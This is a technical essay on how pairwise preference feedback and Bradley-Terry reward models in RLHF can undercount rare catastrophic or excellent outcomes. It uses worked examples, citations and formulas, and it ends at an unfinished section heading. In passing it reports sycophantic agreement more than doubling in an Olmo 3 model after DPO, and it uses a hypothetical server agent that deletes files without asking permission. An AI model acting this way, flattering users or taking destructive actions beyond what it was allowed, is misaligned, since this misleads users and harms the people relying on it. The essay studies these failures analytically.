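# Why Pairwise Preference Feedback Undercounts Rare Catastrophic and Rare Excellent Outcomes

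## How "which is better?" becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. These are usually pairwise preferences, in which a rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one, without stating how much better it is. Developers adopted RLHF because language models first learn to predict the next word of a text, which is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely, and because nobody has a formula for a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

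### From a prompt to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe together. A language model samples from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the same prompt can yield two different outputs. Suppose both correctly warn of a dangerous interaction, but the first is easier to follow. A rater marks the first as better, and the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output. The entry would have the same form if the second output had called a lethal combination safe.

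Ouyang and colleagues collected their comparisons from about 40 contractors. To speed up the work, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at once, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 comparisons from four outputs and 36 from nine. Contractors also graded overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice. The training signal came only from the comparisons. The researchers used the grades and ticked boxes to evaluate the models, and several of the faults were too rare to show significant differences between models.

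Anthropic came closer to using the strength of a preference. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an interface where crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred one response. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary, with equal weight.

Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the output's score. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores give rise to choices. For a prompt *x* and two outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

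$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output 73%, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Chess players will recognise the idea, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out: the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

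Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where *y*_w is the winner of a pair and *y*_l the loser. Because the model predicts probabilities, it allows for disagreement between raters; InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. A score gap therefore measures how predictably raters pick one output over another, and it reflects how much better that output is only to the extent that larger differences in quality make choices more predictable.

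The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy generates fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. No rater reads these outputs; the reward model stands in for the raters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

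$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score that the policy π earns over the prompts in the dataset *D*. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as π departs from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the policy could drift towards outputs unlike any that raters had judged, where the scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's probability under π_ref by exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

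Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, inverts this relation. It expresses an output's score through the ratio of the output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy, and puts that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

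### Utility and lotteries

A reward model's score resembles what economists and philosophers call utility, a number for how good an outcome is, on a scale where the size of differences is meaningful. Utilities can be used to calculate the expected value of an uncertain prospect, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is such a prospect because it randomly samples an output each time a user sends a prompt.

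Suppose a policy gives an adequate answer, worth 1, in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a harmful one, worth −5,000, in the remaining case. Its expected value is 0.999 − 5, or about −4, so a policy that always declined to answer, worth 0, would be better. If the rare answer were instead excellent, worth +5,000, the expected value would be about +6, and five-sixths of it would come from one answer in a thousand.

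This kind of arithmetic requires cardinal feedback, which gives the size of differences as well as the order, but a pairwise preference is ordinal and gives only the order. Someone who knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C can't tell whether getting B for sure is better than an even chance of A or C, because that depends on whether B is closer in value to A or to C.

Under the right conditions, choices can reveal how much better one option is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey a few axioms, the person chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a single utility function. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes the theorem as the result the field relies on when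 it fits a single reward score. He objects that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters, whose preferences drift over time, depend on framing and can violate transitivity when the options are complex. Even if raters were perfectly consistent, the theorem would not show how much they prefer one output to another, because it infers strength of preference from choices between gambles, and raters in the standard pipeline choose between single outputs.

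### Why comparisons and not ratings

If size matters, raters could put a number on each output. Paul Christiano gives reasons not to ask for one in an early blog post, *Optimizing with comparisons*, hosted on Arbital. A reviewer who must rate an action between 0 and 1 has no fixed sense of how good it is in isolation, because that impression depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Ratings would also have to be sensitive, because a system gains nothing from a small improvement that leaves its rating unchanged, and highly consistent from one judgment to the next. Those requirements conflict, and any noise in the ratings adds noise to the training. Christiano writes that it feels much easier to say which of two actions is better.

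Experiments that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 partly support this. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. The researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In tests without human feedback, they also fitted the reward model either to comparisons or to the true numerical rewards. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that a network struggled to predict them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Comparisons thus made learning easier on the robot tasks by smoothing out variation in size that a cardinal signal would have carried.

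Christiano's post considers whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. It uses a comparison function *C*(*a*, *a*′) that is positive when action *a* is better than *a*′ and negative when it is worse. The function could be graded, but the post suggests that reviewers might find it easiest to answer only +1 or −1. Training draws two actions from the current model, compares them, and changes the model so that it wins more often. In effect, the model plays a zero-sum game against itself. If training converges, it reaches the game's minimax equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This equilibrium is the best action if preferences are transitive, but it can be a mixture of actions if they are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

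For most of the applications Christiano had in mind, especially human feedback, this equilibrium is "perfectly fine" even if the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is, because no alternative reliably outperforms what the training settles on. For any action *x* that the trained model still uses and any other action *y*, there is some plausible third action *z* against which *x* does better than *y* does.

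The argument is strong when one action is clearly the best and the model can always choose it, because identifying the best action doesn't require knowing how much better it is than the others. The argument is weaker when outcomes are uncertain, and much then depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees all the possible consequences of two actions can consider how bad a disaster would be and vote against even a small chance of it, but one who sees only how each action turned out cannot. An action that is slightly better than a safe alternative nearly every time, but occasionally disastrous, can then pass Christiano's test, because the test depends on whether an action wins and ignores how bad its losses are.

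### Pairwise feedback in the models of 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons were central to InstructGPT's training. Developers have since added other sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, they check answers automatically against a known solution or a set of tests, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, they write rubrics, which list explicit criteria for a good response. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a language model acting as judge assesses each criterion, and the developers combine the verdicts into one reward. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which concerns models that search for sources and write long answers with citations, the judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A rubric can therefore grade an output without comparing it with another, but once an output scores 0 on a criterion, a more disastrous failure on that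 criterion does not lower the reward further.

Laboratories mix these sources in different proportions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used rule-based checks and test cases wherever a task allowed them. For the remaining tasks, it dropped the conventional reward model, which needs a lot of human annotation. Instead, it wrote rubrics and trained the language model itself to judge outputs, which took only a small set of human annotations.

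The Allen Institute for AI still used pairwise training for the model presented in *Olmo 3* (2025), which learned from example answers, then from pairs through DPO, and finally from verifiable rewards. Few of the pairs were judged by a person, as in the medicine example above. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs produced by a heuristic, another 125,000 judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 with several turns of conversation. The institute's purpose had also shifted from teaching human values towards improving the model's abilities. Its engineers paired responses with much worse ones because they held that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. The size of the difference therefore influenced which pairs they chose, but the label on each pair still records only which response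 won.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with its user to please, more than doubled after DPO, and later training on verifiable rewards did not undo the change. Developers have also returned to comparisons in some places where they had first tried grades. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two methods, Tournament-GRPO and ArenaRL, that repeatedly compare answers to the same question when rubric scores cannot reliably tell them apart. Christiano's post describes a similar difficulty with ratings.

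These cases fit Lambert's rule of thumb that developers use preferences when a task has no right answer. He adds that nearly everyone who trains on preferences reduces graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected". It is harder to establish how much the biggest commercial laboratories rely on preferences, because they keep most of their training data and methods private.

Many requests to language models have no right answer to check against, and some are high-stakes. One reply in a million might lead to someone's death, and another might solve a problem that no one else could. If raters, human or automated, mark only which of two outputs is better, does training still push a model away from the first reply and towards the second as strongly as the stakes warrant? If not, at which step is information about the size of the outcome lost, and how could it be restored?

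## Comparing two samples: chance of winning against expected value

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to clean up its servers and values each run in minutes of an engineer's time. A safe policy asks permission before it deletes anything, and each of its runs counts as 0. A risky policy deletes without asking. In 999 of 1,000 runs, this saves the engineer a minute (+1). In the remaining run, it destroys files that take 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks, to rebuild (−10,000).

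An evaluator draws one run from each policy and marks the one with the better outcome. The risky policy wins 99.9% of the time, but its expected value is 0.999 − 10, or about −9. The company would lose about nine minutes per run, on average, by choosing it.

Pairwise comparison can also undercount a rare excellent outcome. Suppose a thorough policy spends an extra minute of the engineer's time on every run to check the backups. In 999 of every 1,000 runs it finds nothing, which is worth −1. In the other it catches a fault that would have wasted four weeks, which is worth +10,000. This policy loses 99.9% of its comparisons with the safe policy, but its expected value is about +9 per run.

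The comparisons stay the same however large the rare outcome is:

| Value of the risky policy's rare outcome | Win rate against the safe policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.9% | +0.997 |
| −999 | 99.9% | 0 |
| −10,000 | 99.9% | −9.001 |
| −10,000,000 | 99.9% | −9,999.001 |

The company should adopt the risky policy if the rare outcome is a loss of two minutes and reject it if the loss is 10,000 minutes, but it could not learn which case it is in from any number of these labels.

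Rarity causes a separate problem that affects both methods. An evaluator has a 37% chance of never seeing the disaster in 1,000 pairwise comparisons, and the same chance in 1,000 graded runs. The methods differ once the disaster occurs. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, the grades add up to −9,001, so the company can see that the policy is bad, while the comparisons still favour the policy by 999 to 1.

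### How far a rare event can move each measure

The example illustrates a general limit. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the win rate between two policies as the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first policy's output, taken over the prompts and over the outputs that each policy might draw. Suppose a developer changes a policy so that its outcomes differ only when some event *E* occurs, and *E* has probability *p*. The event could be a rare prompt, a rare output or a rare circumstance. Call the old outcome *Y*, the new one *Y*′ and the opponent's *Z*, and let *w*(*y*, *z*) be the probability that a rater prefers *y* to *z*, with ties counted as half. Nothing changes outside *E*, so the win rate *W* moves by

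$$|W' - W| = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w(Y',Z) - w(Y,Z))\,\mathbf{1}_E\big]\Big| \;\le\; p$$

The inequality holds because *w* lies between 0 and 1 and so can't change by more than 1. The same step for the expected value *V* of a utility *u* gives

$$V' - V = \mathbb{E}\big[(u(Y') - u(Y))\,\mathbf{1}_E\big] = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[u(Y') - u(Y) \mid E\big]$$

The change in win rate can't exceed *p*, regardless of the opponent or what happens in *E*. The change in expected value is *p* times the average change in utility within *E*, and it can be arbitrarily large unless utility is bounded.

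If the developer teaches the risky agent to ask permission in the one dangerous run, the outcome of that run becomes 0, a tie with the safe policy. The agent's expected value rises by 10 minutes per run, from −9 to +1, but its win rate rises only from 99.9% to 99.95%. Now suppose the agent is compared with an evenly matched rival, and the developer instead makes the agent's reports a little easier to read, which turns 2% of its comparisons from losses into wins. Its win rate rises by 2 percentage points, 20 times the most that eliminating a one-in-a-thousand disaster could add. A developer who wants the largest increase in win rate will therefore work on the reports.

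The bound does little harm when the stakes are modest. If the worst run lost ten minutes, it would lower the risky policy's average by only 0.01 minutes, and ignoring it would be reasonable. The chance of winning and the expected value diverge when a rare outcome is about 1/*p* times as large as the everyday ones, which is why the break-even point in the table is −999.

### Win rates that run in circles

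Ranking policies by expected value can't produce a loop, but ranking them by win rate can, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A. For example, three three-sided dice with the faces {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} each average 5. Rolling the first against the second has nine equally likely results. The 9 beats all three of the second die's faces, and the 2 and the 4 each beat only the 1, so the first die wins five times in nine. Counting the other pairs the same way shows that the second die beats the third, and the third beats the first, also five times in nine.

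A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results gives all three dice the same score, because each beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin. The model therefore wrongly predicts an even chance in every match. The equal scores happen to match the dice's equal averages. But if the 9 is repainted as 9,000, the first die's average rises from 5 to 3,002, and the third die still beats it five times in nine. No other comparison changes either, so the fitted scores stay equal. The minimax equilibrium that Christiano's post relies on is also unchanged, with each die rolled a third of the time.

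A cycle can form even when the averages differ. In a set of four dice devised by the statistician Bradley Efron, each die in the cycle beats the next with probability 2/3. The die with faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 averages 2⅔, yet it beats a die that shows 3 on every face.

*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) studies a decision-maker who ranks two lotteries by drawing once from each and seeing which draw is higher. A rater does the same when comparing one sample from each of two policies. If three lotteries are compared in pairs this way, with fresh draws each time, the results form a cycle at most 8 times in 27, or about 30%. The worst case has one lottery that always pays 2, another that pays 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, and another that pays 3 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. All three have an expected value of 2.

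Rubinstein and Segal conclude that few cycles in someone's choices are weak evidence of a stable preference, because random sampling alone produces few cycles among three options. Likewise, a developer who finds almost no contradictions in a set of labels has not shown that the labels follow a scale of utility. Comparisons between the safe and risky policies produce very consistent labels, but those labels rank the policies in the wrong order.

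Cycles are also a milder problem than the one in the running example. Rubinstein and Segal cite a result by Richard Savage that in a cycle of three independent lotteries, at least one of the win probabilities is no higher than about 62%. There is no such limit on how often a worse policy can beat a better one. The risky policy wins 99.9% of the time, and its win rate could get arbitrarily close to 100% if its disaster were rarer and proportionately larger.

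### The most probable winner in statistics and decision theory

The same problem arises when statisticians choose between two methods of estimating an unknown quantity. In 1937 E. J. G. Pitman proposed choosing the one that is more likely to land closer to the truth. The usual alternative is to compare average squared errors, which makes large misses count heavily. Suppose one estimator misses by 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and by 10,000 in the other, while another always misses by 2. Pitman's criterion favours the first because it is closer to the truth 99.9% of the time, but its average squared error is about 100,000, against 4 for the second. Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993), in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion*, argue that the criterion leads to paradoxes, and they consider the most dramatic to be that its preferences can form cycles.

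In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth published a collection of probability paradoxes about choosing among random alternatives. In a well-known example of this type, a diner rates pies from 1 to 6 and always orders the one most likely to be best. Apple is always a 3. Blueberry is a 1 on 51% of days and a 5 on the rest. Cherry is a 2 on 56% of days, a 4 on 22% and a 6 on 22%. Apple beats blueberry 51% of the time and cherry 56% of the time, so the diner orders apple when the menu offers it with one other pie. When the menu offers all three, apple is best on only 29% of days, cherry on 33% and blueberry on 38%, so the diner switches to blueberry. Cherry has the highest average rating, at 3.32, but the diner never orders it when apple is available.

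The pies matter for preference training because they show that which option is "most likely to be best" can depend on how many are compared at once. OpenAI's researchers chose how many to compare when they split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs. When outcomes are random, as with the pies, the option that wins the most pairwise comparisons can differ from the one that is most often best overall, and neither necessarily has the highest average.

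In *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, Blavatskyy (2006) derives this rule from a set of axioms, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from theirs. The rule only requires that outcomes can be ranked. Transitivity isn't among the axioms, since the rule can violate it. Blavatskyy instead uses an axiom called fanning-in, which he concedes is "arguably the least intuitively appealing" of the set.

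Two lotteries show what fanning-in implies. Lottery A gives the worst possible outcome with probability *p* and otherwise the best. Lottery B gives the second-best outcome with probability *q* and otherwise the best. B wins whenever A gives the worst outcome, which has probability *p*. A wins when it gives the best outcome and B doesn't, which has probability (1 − *p*)*q*. These chances are equal when *q* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone who follows the rule is indifferent between a 1-in-1,000 chance of the worst outcome and a 1-in-999 chance of the second best. If the utility gap between the best and worst outcomes is 10,000 times the gap between the best and second best, a person who maximises expected utility would rather have the second best for certain than take that 1-in-1,000 risk.

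Blavatskyy's rule also settles a choice that order alone leaves open, between a middling outcome for sure and an even chance of a better or a worse one. A person who prefers the most probable winner is always indifferent between the two, whether the worse outcome is a mild disappointment or a death. Blavatskyy describes the rule as a simple heuristic that ignores some of the available information, and suggests that it suits choices between lotteries with equal or similar expected values. With rare disasters and rare triumphs, the expected values are far apart.

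Researchers dispute whether people actually choose this way. In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported apparent cycles after testing 100 participants on 11 sets of three gambles. They designed each set so that someone who prefers the gamble more likely to win would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that their statistical tests can't properly separate people with cyclic preferences from people whose choices mix several transitive ones. The dispute matters less for preference training, because raters who see one outcome from each policy never choose between the gambles themselves, and their choices compare the policies by how often each one wins regardless.

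The win ratio, which many clinical trials now report, is a partial remedy. Researchers calculate it by pairing treated patients with untreated ones. Oakes explains in *On the Intransitivity of the Win Ratio* that researchers compare each pair first on the most serious outcome, such as time to death, and use a lesser one, such as time to hospital admission, only if the first comparison doesn't decide a winner. This stops a minor benefit from outweighing a death within a pair, but a win on hospital admission still counts as much as a win on survival when researchers total the wins. Oakes shows that the method can also produce cycles when researchers follow some patients for longer than others.

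### What preference data can support without further assumptions

A developer who wants to avoid these paradoxes cannot use preference data alone to evaluate models on anything other than wins, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy*. In their setup, someone chooses a distribution of prompts and two models to compete on them, and raters supply, for each prompt and pair of outputs, a probability of preferring one output to the other. An evaluation takes a model, an opponent, the prompts and these probabilities and returns a number. Zhang and Ranganath call an evaluation grounded in the data if it meets two conditions.

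Preference-consistency applies when there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one possible output. It requires the model's value to be *h*(*P*), where *P* is the probability that raters prefer the model's output and *h* is a strictly increasing function that is the same for every prompt and pair of outputs. Prevalence-consistency requires the evaluation to weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 on a share *a* of occasions and like model 2 on the rest, its value must be *a* times the value of model 1 plus (1 − *a*) times the value of model 2. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

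The proof takes two steps. Preference-consistency fixes the value of each single case at *h*(*P*). Any prompt distribution, model and opponent are mixtures of single cases, and prevalence-consistency forces the value of a mixture to be the weighted average of its parts. So the only grounded evaluations have the form

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

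where π is the model and π₀ its opponent. If *h* leaves probabilities as they are, this is the ordinary win rate. If *h* is the logit function, which is the inverse of the logistic, and if raters obey the Bradley-Terry model, it is the average reward score minus the opponent's. Average reward is thus a kind of win rate too.

Expected value satisfies prevalence-consistency, because it also weights each case by its frequency, but it fails preference-consistency. Suppose every rater rejects one output for its clumsy wording and another because following its advice would kill the user. The probability of preference is 0 in both cases, so a grounded evaluation must give both the same value, *h*(0), and the difference in severity is lost before any averaging.

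Zhang and Ranganath defend preference-consistency by pointing out that, without it, a model could earn a high value while producing only outputs that raters reject. This supports a weaker condition than the one they impose. If an evaluation gave every rejected output a negative value and every preferred one a positive value, with larger magnitudes where more is at stake, no model that produced only rejected outputs would score well. But such an evaluation needs a measure of the stakes, which preference data don't contain. The theorem is best read as a limit on what those data can support, not as a reason to prefer a policy that wins often to one that does more good. Estimating expected value requires additional information or assumptions.

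The free choice of *h* can magnify differences in how much evaluators agree, but this restores the missing information only as far as agreement tracks severity. In the running example, evaluators always prefer the risky policy's ordinary run to the safe run and never prefer its disaster. If a developer sets *h*(1) = 1 and *h*(0) = −10,000, the formula returns −9, the correct expected value. But it would also subtract 10,000 for every other unanimous loss, including one over a spelling mistake.

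Zhang and Ranganath also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters under three choices of *h*, on two datasets and at several regularisation strengths. No choice was consistently better than the others, and success in optimising the objective predicted the final win rate much better than the choice of *h* did. They judged the results by ordinary win rate, so they couldn't tell from the experiment whether one choice handles rare, severe outcomes better than another.

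### Leaderboards

Public rankings of models are also based on win rates. On LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site's operators fit Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publish them on a scale like chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, the risky policy would score about 1,200 points higher than the safe one.

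Real competitors are closer together, and a rare disaster barely changes their ratings. Suppose two models each win half of their matches, and one begins to give disastrous answers to one prompt in 1,000. It would have lost half of those matches anyway, so its win rate falls from 50% to 49.95%, or about a third of an Elo point. The site would need about four million votes between the two models for that drop to equal two standard errors. By comparison, a change of style that wins an extra 2% of matches would raise the model's rating by about 14 points. These figures assume that voters recognise disastrous answers.

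A model's rank also depends on its opponents. Munos and colleagues note that an Elo score varies with the pool of responses used for comparison. Averaging a model's wins over a pool of other models is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule. If the three dice were models, the operators could rank any of them first by matching it more often against the die it usually beats.

Leaderboards are still useful for predicting which model a visitor is likely to prefer on an ordinary prompt, and someone choosing an assistant for everyday writing may need little more. A hospital or a bank has to look for rare failures separately, because a model can rise on the leaderboard while those failures become more common.

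### When order alone is enough

Pairwise comparisons can still lead to the best policy, but only if the rater sees everything that matters about each option, the developer can improve the output for one prompt without making it worse for another, and the policy can give its best output every time.

If all of this holds, comparisons reveal the best output for each prompt, and the policy learns to give it. The policy's expected value is a sum over prompts, each weighted by its frequency. Giving the best output for every prompt makes each term as large as possible, so the policy can maximize the sum without a record of how far the best output is ahead of the next. Zhang and Ranganath prove a similar result. If raters obey the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can choose freely, the best policies under every version of the win rate are those that give only the highest-scoring outputs, regardless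 of the function *h* or the opponent.

Comparisons can also guide a gradual search. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) describes how comparisons between very close alternatives reveal the direction in which an objective rises most steeply, but not how steeply it rises. A search that follows these directions can reach a peak, but the comparisons don't show how high that peak is or whether another would have been worth the effort to reach.

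In the running example, suppose the agent can recognise the dangerous run and an evaluator can see that the files have no backup. The evaluator would then prefer asking in that run and deleting in the other 999. The agent could learn this from ordinary comparisons, for an expected value of about +1, which is better than either original policy. If the agent can't tell the runs apart, it has to choose between two gambles. Which one the evaluator prefers then depends on whether they know the odds and the damage or see only how a single run turned out, as it did for Christiano's reviewer.

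People who rate language model answers often don't see what happens when someone acts on them. The same advice may help most people who ask for it but badly harm a few whose circumstances the rater doesn't know. Different raters may also have different people in mind when they judge the advice.

Developers can't optimise each prompt separately either, because one network answers them all and a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. To decide whether such a change is worthwhile, they need to know how much is at stake on each prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm with only ordinal feedback can always pick the most preferred model from whatever set is feasible, since the feedback doesn't show how to trade one prompt against another. The conflict also appears in ordinary training. In a DPO run that the paper examines, the overall loss fell, but 27%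 of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Finally, a trained policy rarely produces only one output, because it samples and the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by twice the penalty's strength β, the trained policy still produces the worse one about 12% of the time. The size of the score gap determines how often the worse output appears, and different versions of the win rate no longer have the same best policy.

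Munos and colleagues observe that maximising the score can conflict with maximising the chance of winning even when the Bradley-Terry model fits raters perfectly. They treat this as a drawback of reward scores, but when disasters are rare, maximising the score can be the better choice. If the three outcomes in the running example have scores equal to their utilities (0 for the safe run, +1 for the ordinary risky run and −10,000 for the disaster), raters prefer the ordinary risky run to the safe one 73% of the time and practically never prefer the disaster. The risky policy still wins about 73% of its comparisons, but its average score is about −9, which correctly ranks it below the safe policy. The ranking is correct because the example assumes that scores equal utilities, whereas a reward model has to learn its scores from raters' choices.

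## Fitting reward scores: how much of a large gap survives

Standard training maximises a policy's average score, so a rare disaster can count in full only if its score is low enough. If the file-deleting agent's ordinary run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0, the 10,000-minute disaster has to score below −999 for training to favour the safe agent. If the reward model gives the disaster only −20, the file-deleting agent averages +0.979 and training favours it instead. So it matters whether a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences gives the disaster a score of the right size.

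### Near-certain choices look alike

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wider score gap makes reversals, in which a rater picks the lower-scoring output, much rarer. It also weakens the pair's influence on training:

| Score gap | Reversed choices | Pull on the scores, relative to an undecided pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 1/75 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1/11,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1/243 million |

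A developer can tell a gap of 20 from a gap of 10 only by the absence of reversals. Ruling out a gap of 10 with 95% confidence would take about 66,000 comparisons of the same pair with no reversals.

Training runs into the same limit. Let *d* be the winner's score minus the loser's. Widening *d* from 0 to 5 removes 99% of the loss on a pair, and widening it from 5 to 10,000 can remove only the remaining 1%. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient, which determines how a pair changes the network's parameters θ, as

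$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \big(\sigma(d) - 1\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r_w - r_l\big)$$

where *r*_w and *r*_l are the scores of the winner and the loser. The factor σ(*d*) − 1 is the prediction error. It equals −½ for an undecided pair and approaches 0 as the model becomes confident of the right answer, which is sensible if the goal is to predict choices. In the simplest case, where each training step widens the gap in proportion to this error, the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a gap of 20 then takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10, and reaching 10,000 takes a number of steps with more than 4,300 digits.

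The other factor measures how sensitive the gap is to the parameters. Xie and colleagues show that it tends to be small when the network represents the two outputs similarly. If two answers differ only in a misplaced decimal point in a dose, the update can therefore be weak even when the model ranks them wrongly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs for testing reward models, updates were weakest for reasoning pairs, where correct and incorrect answers often look almost the same. Their remedy, NormBT, gives more weight to pairs with similar representations, and it improved results on the reasoning category by over 5%. The update then depends mainly on prediction error, so it still doesn't depend on how much damage the mistake would do.

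If raters never reverse a choice, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss slightly, so no finite gap minimises it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for labels that record degrees of preference: once a model places every example at its correct level, multiplying all its scores and cut-offs by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. The size of such a gap then depends on when the developer stops training, any penalty for large values, and what the network has learned from other pairs, so a score of −20 for a disaster that always loses does not measure how bad the disaster is.

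A developer could estimate moderate gaps by asking many raters about the same pair and counting reversals, but most pairs get a single label. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. In a typical preference dataset, each output appears once, so *N* outputs yield only *N*/2 comparisons. Estimating *N* separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. A reward model instead learns which features go with winning, so an output's score comes mostly from comparisons of outputs that the network represents similarly. If a disastrous output resembles little else in the data, the model has to extrapolate its score.

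### Adding up small gaps

Scores can still be far apart despite saturation, because gaps add up. Suppose five steps lead from a good output to a terrible one, and raters prefer the better output 88% of the time at each step. Each step is a gap of 2, so the total gap is 10, even though raters would almost never prefer the terrible output in a direct comparison.

Estimating a gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 direct comparisons, but only about 950 with a chain, split evenly among its five steps. The method works because raters are inconsistent. If they made no mistakes, the better output would win every comparison at every step, and the developer would learn the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps.

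Sun and colleagues give similar advice based on their theory of neural reward models. They convert an error in a predicted probability *p* into an error in a score gap by dividing it by *p*(1 − *p*). This multiplies the error by 4 for an evenly matched pair, by about 150 at a gap of 5, and by about 22,000 at a gap of 10. They therefore recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward. They also prove that the fitted scores converge to the true reward, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds and the true reward is smooth enough.

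Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a developer need not even know the curve that links score gaps to choice probabilities. Suppose two sets of scores explain all the choices equally well. Kallus's condition is that the gaps in one set are then an increasing function *m* of the gaps in the other. If *u* is the gap between a first and a second output, and *v* the gap between the second and a third, the gap between the first and the third is *u* + *v* in either set, so

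$$m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$$

The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. The two sets can therefore differ only in their overall scale and in a constant for each prompt. Neither difference affects which policy is best once the developer fixes how far a policy may depart from the reference policy.

This is a serious answer to the claim that ordinal labels can never reveal the size of a reward gap, but it holds only if two conditions are met. The comparisons must include enough sets of three outputs to connect every large gap to small ones, and the probability of a choice must depend only on the reward gap, in the same way for every prompt and pair of outputs.

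### Where the chain breaks

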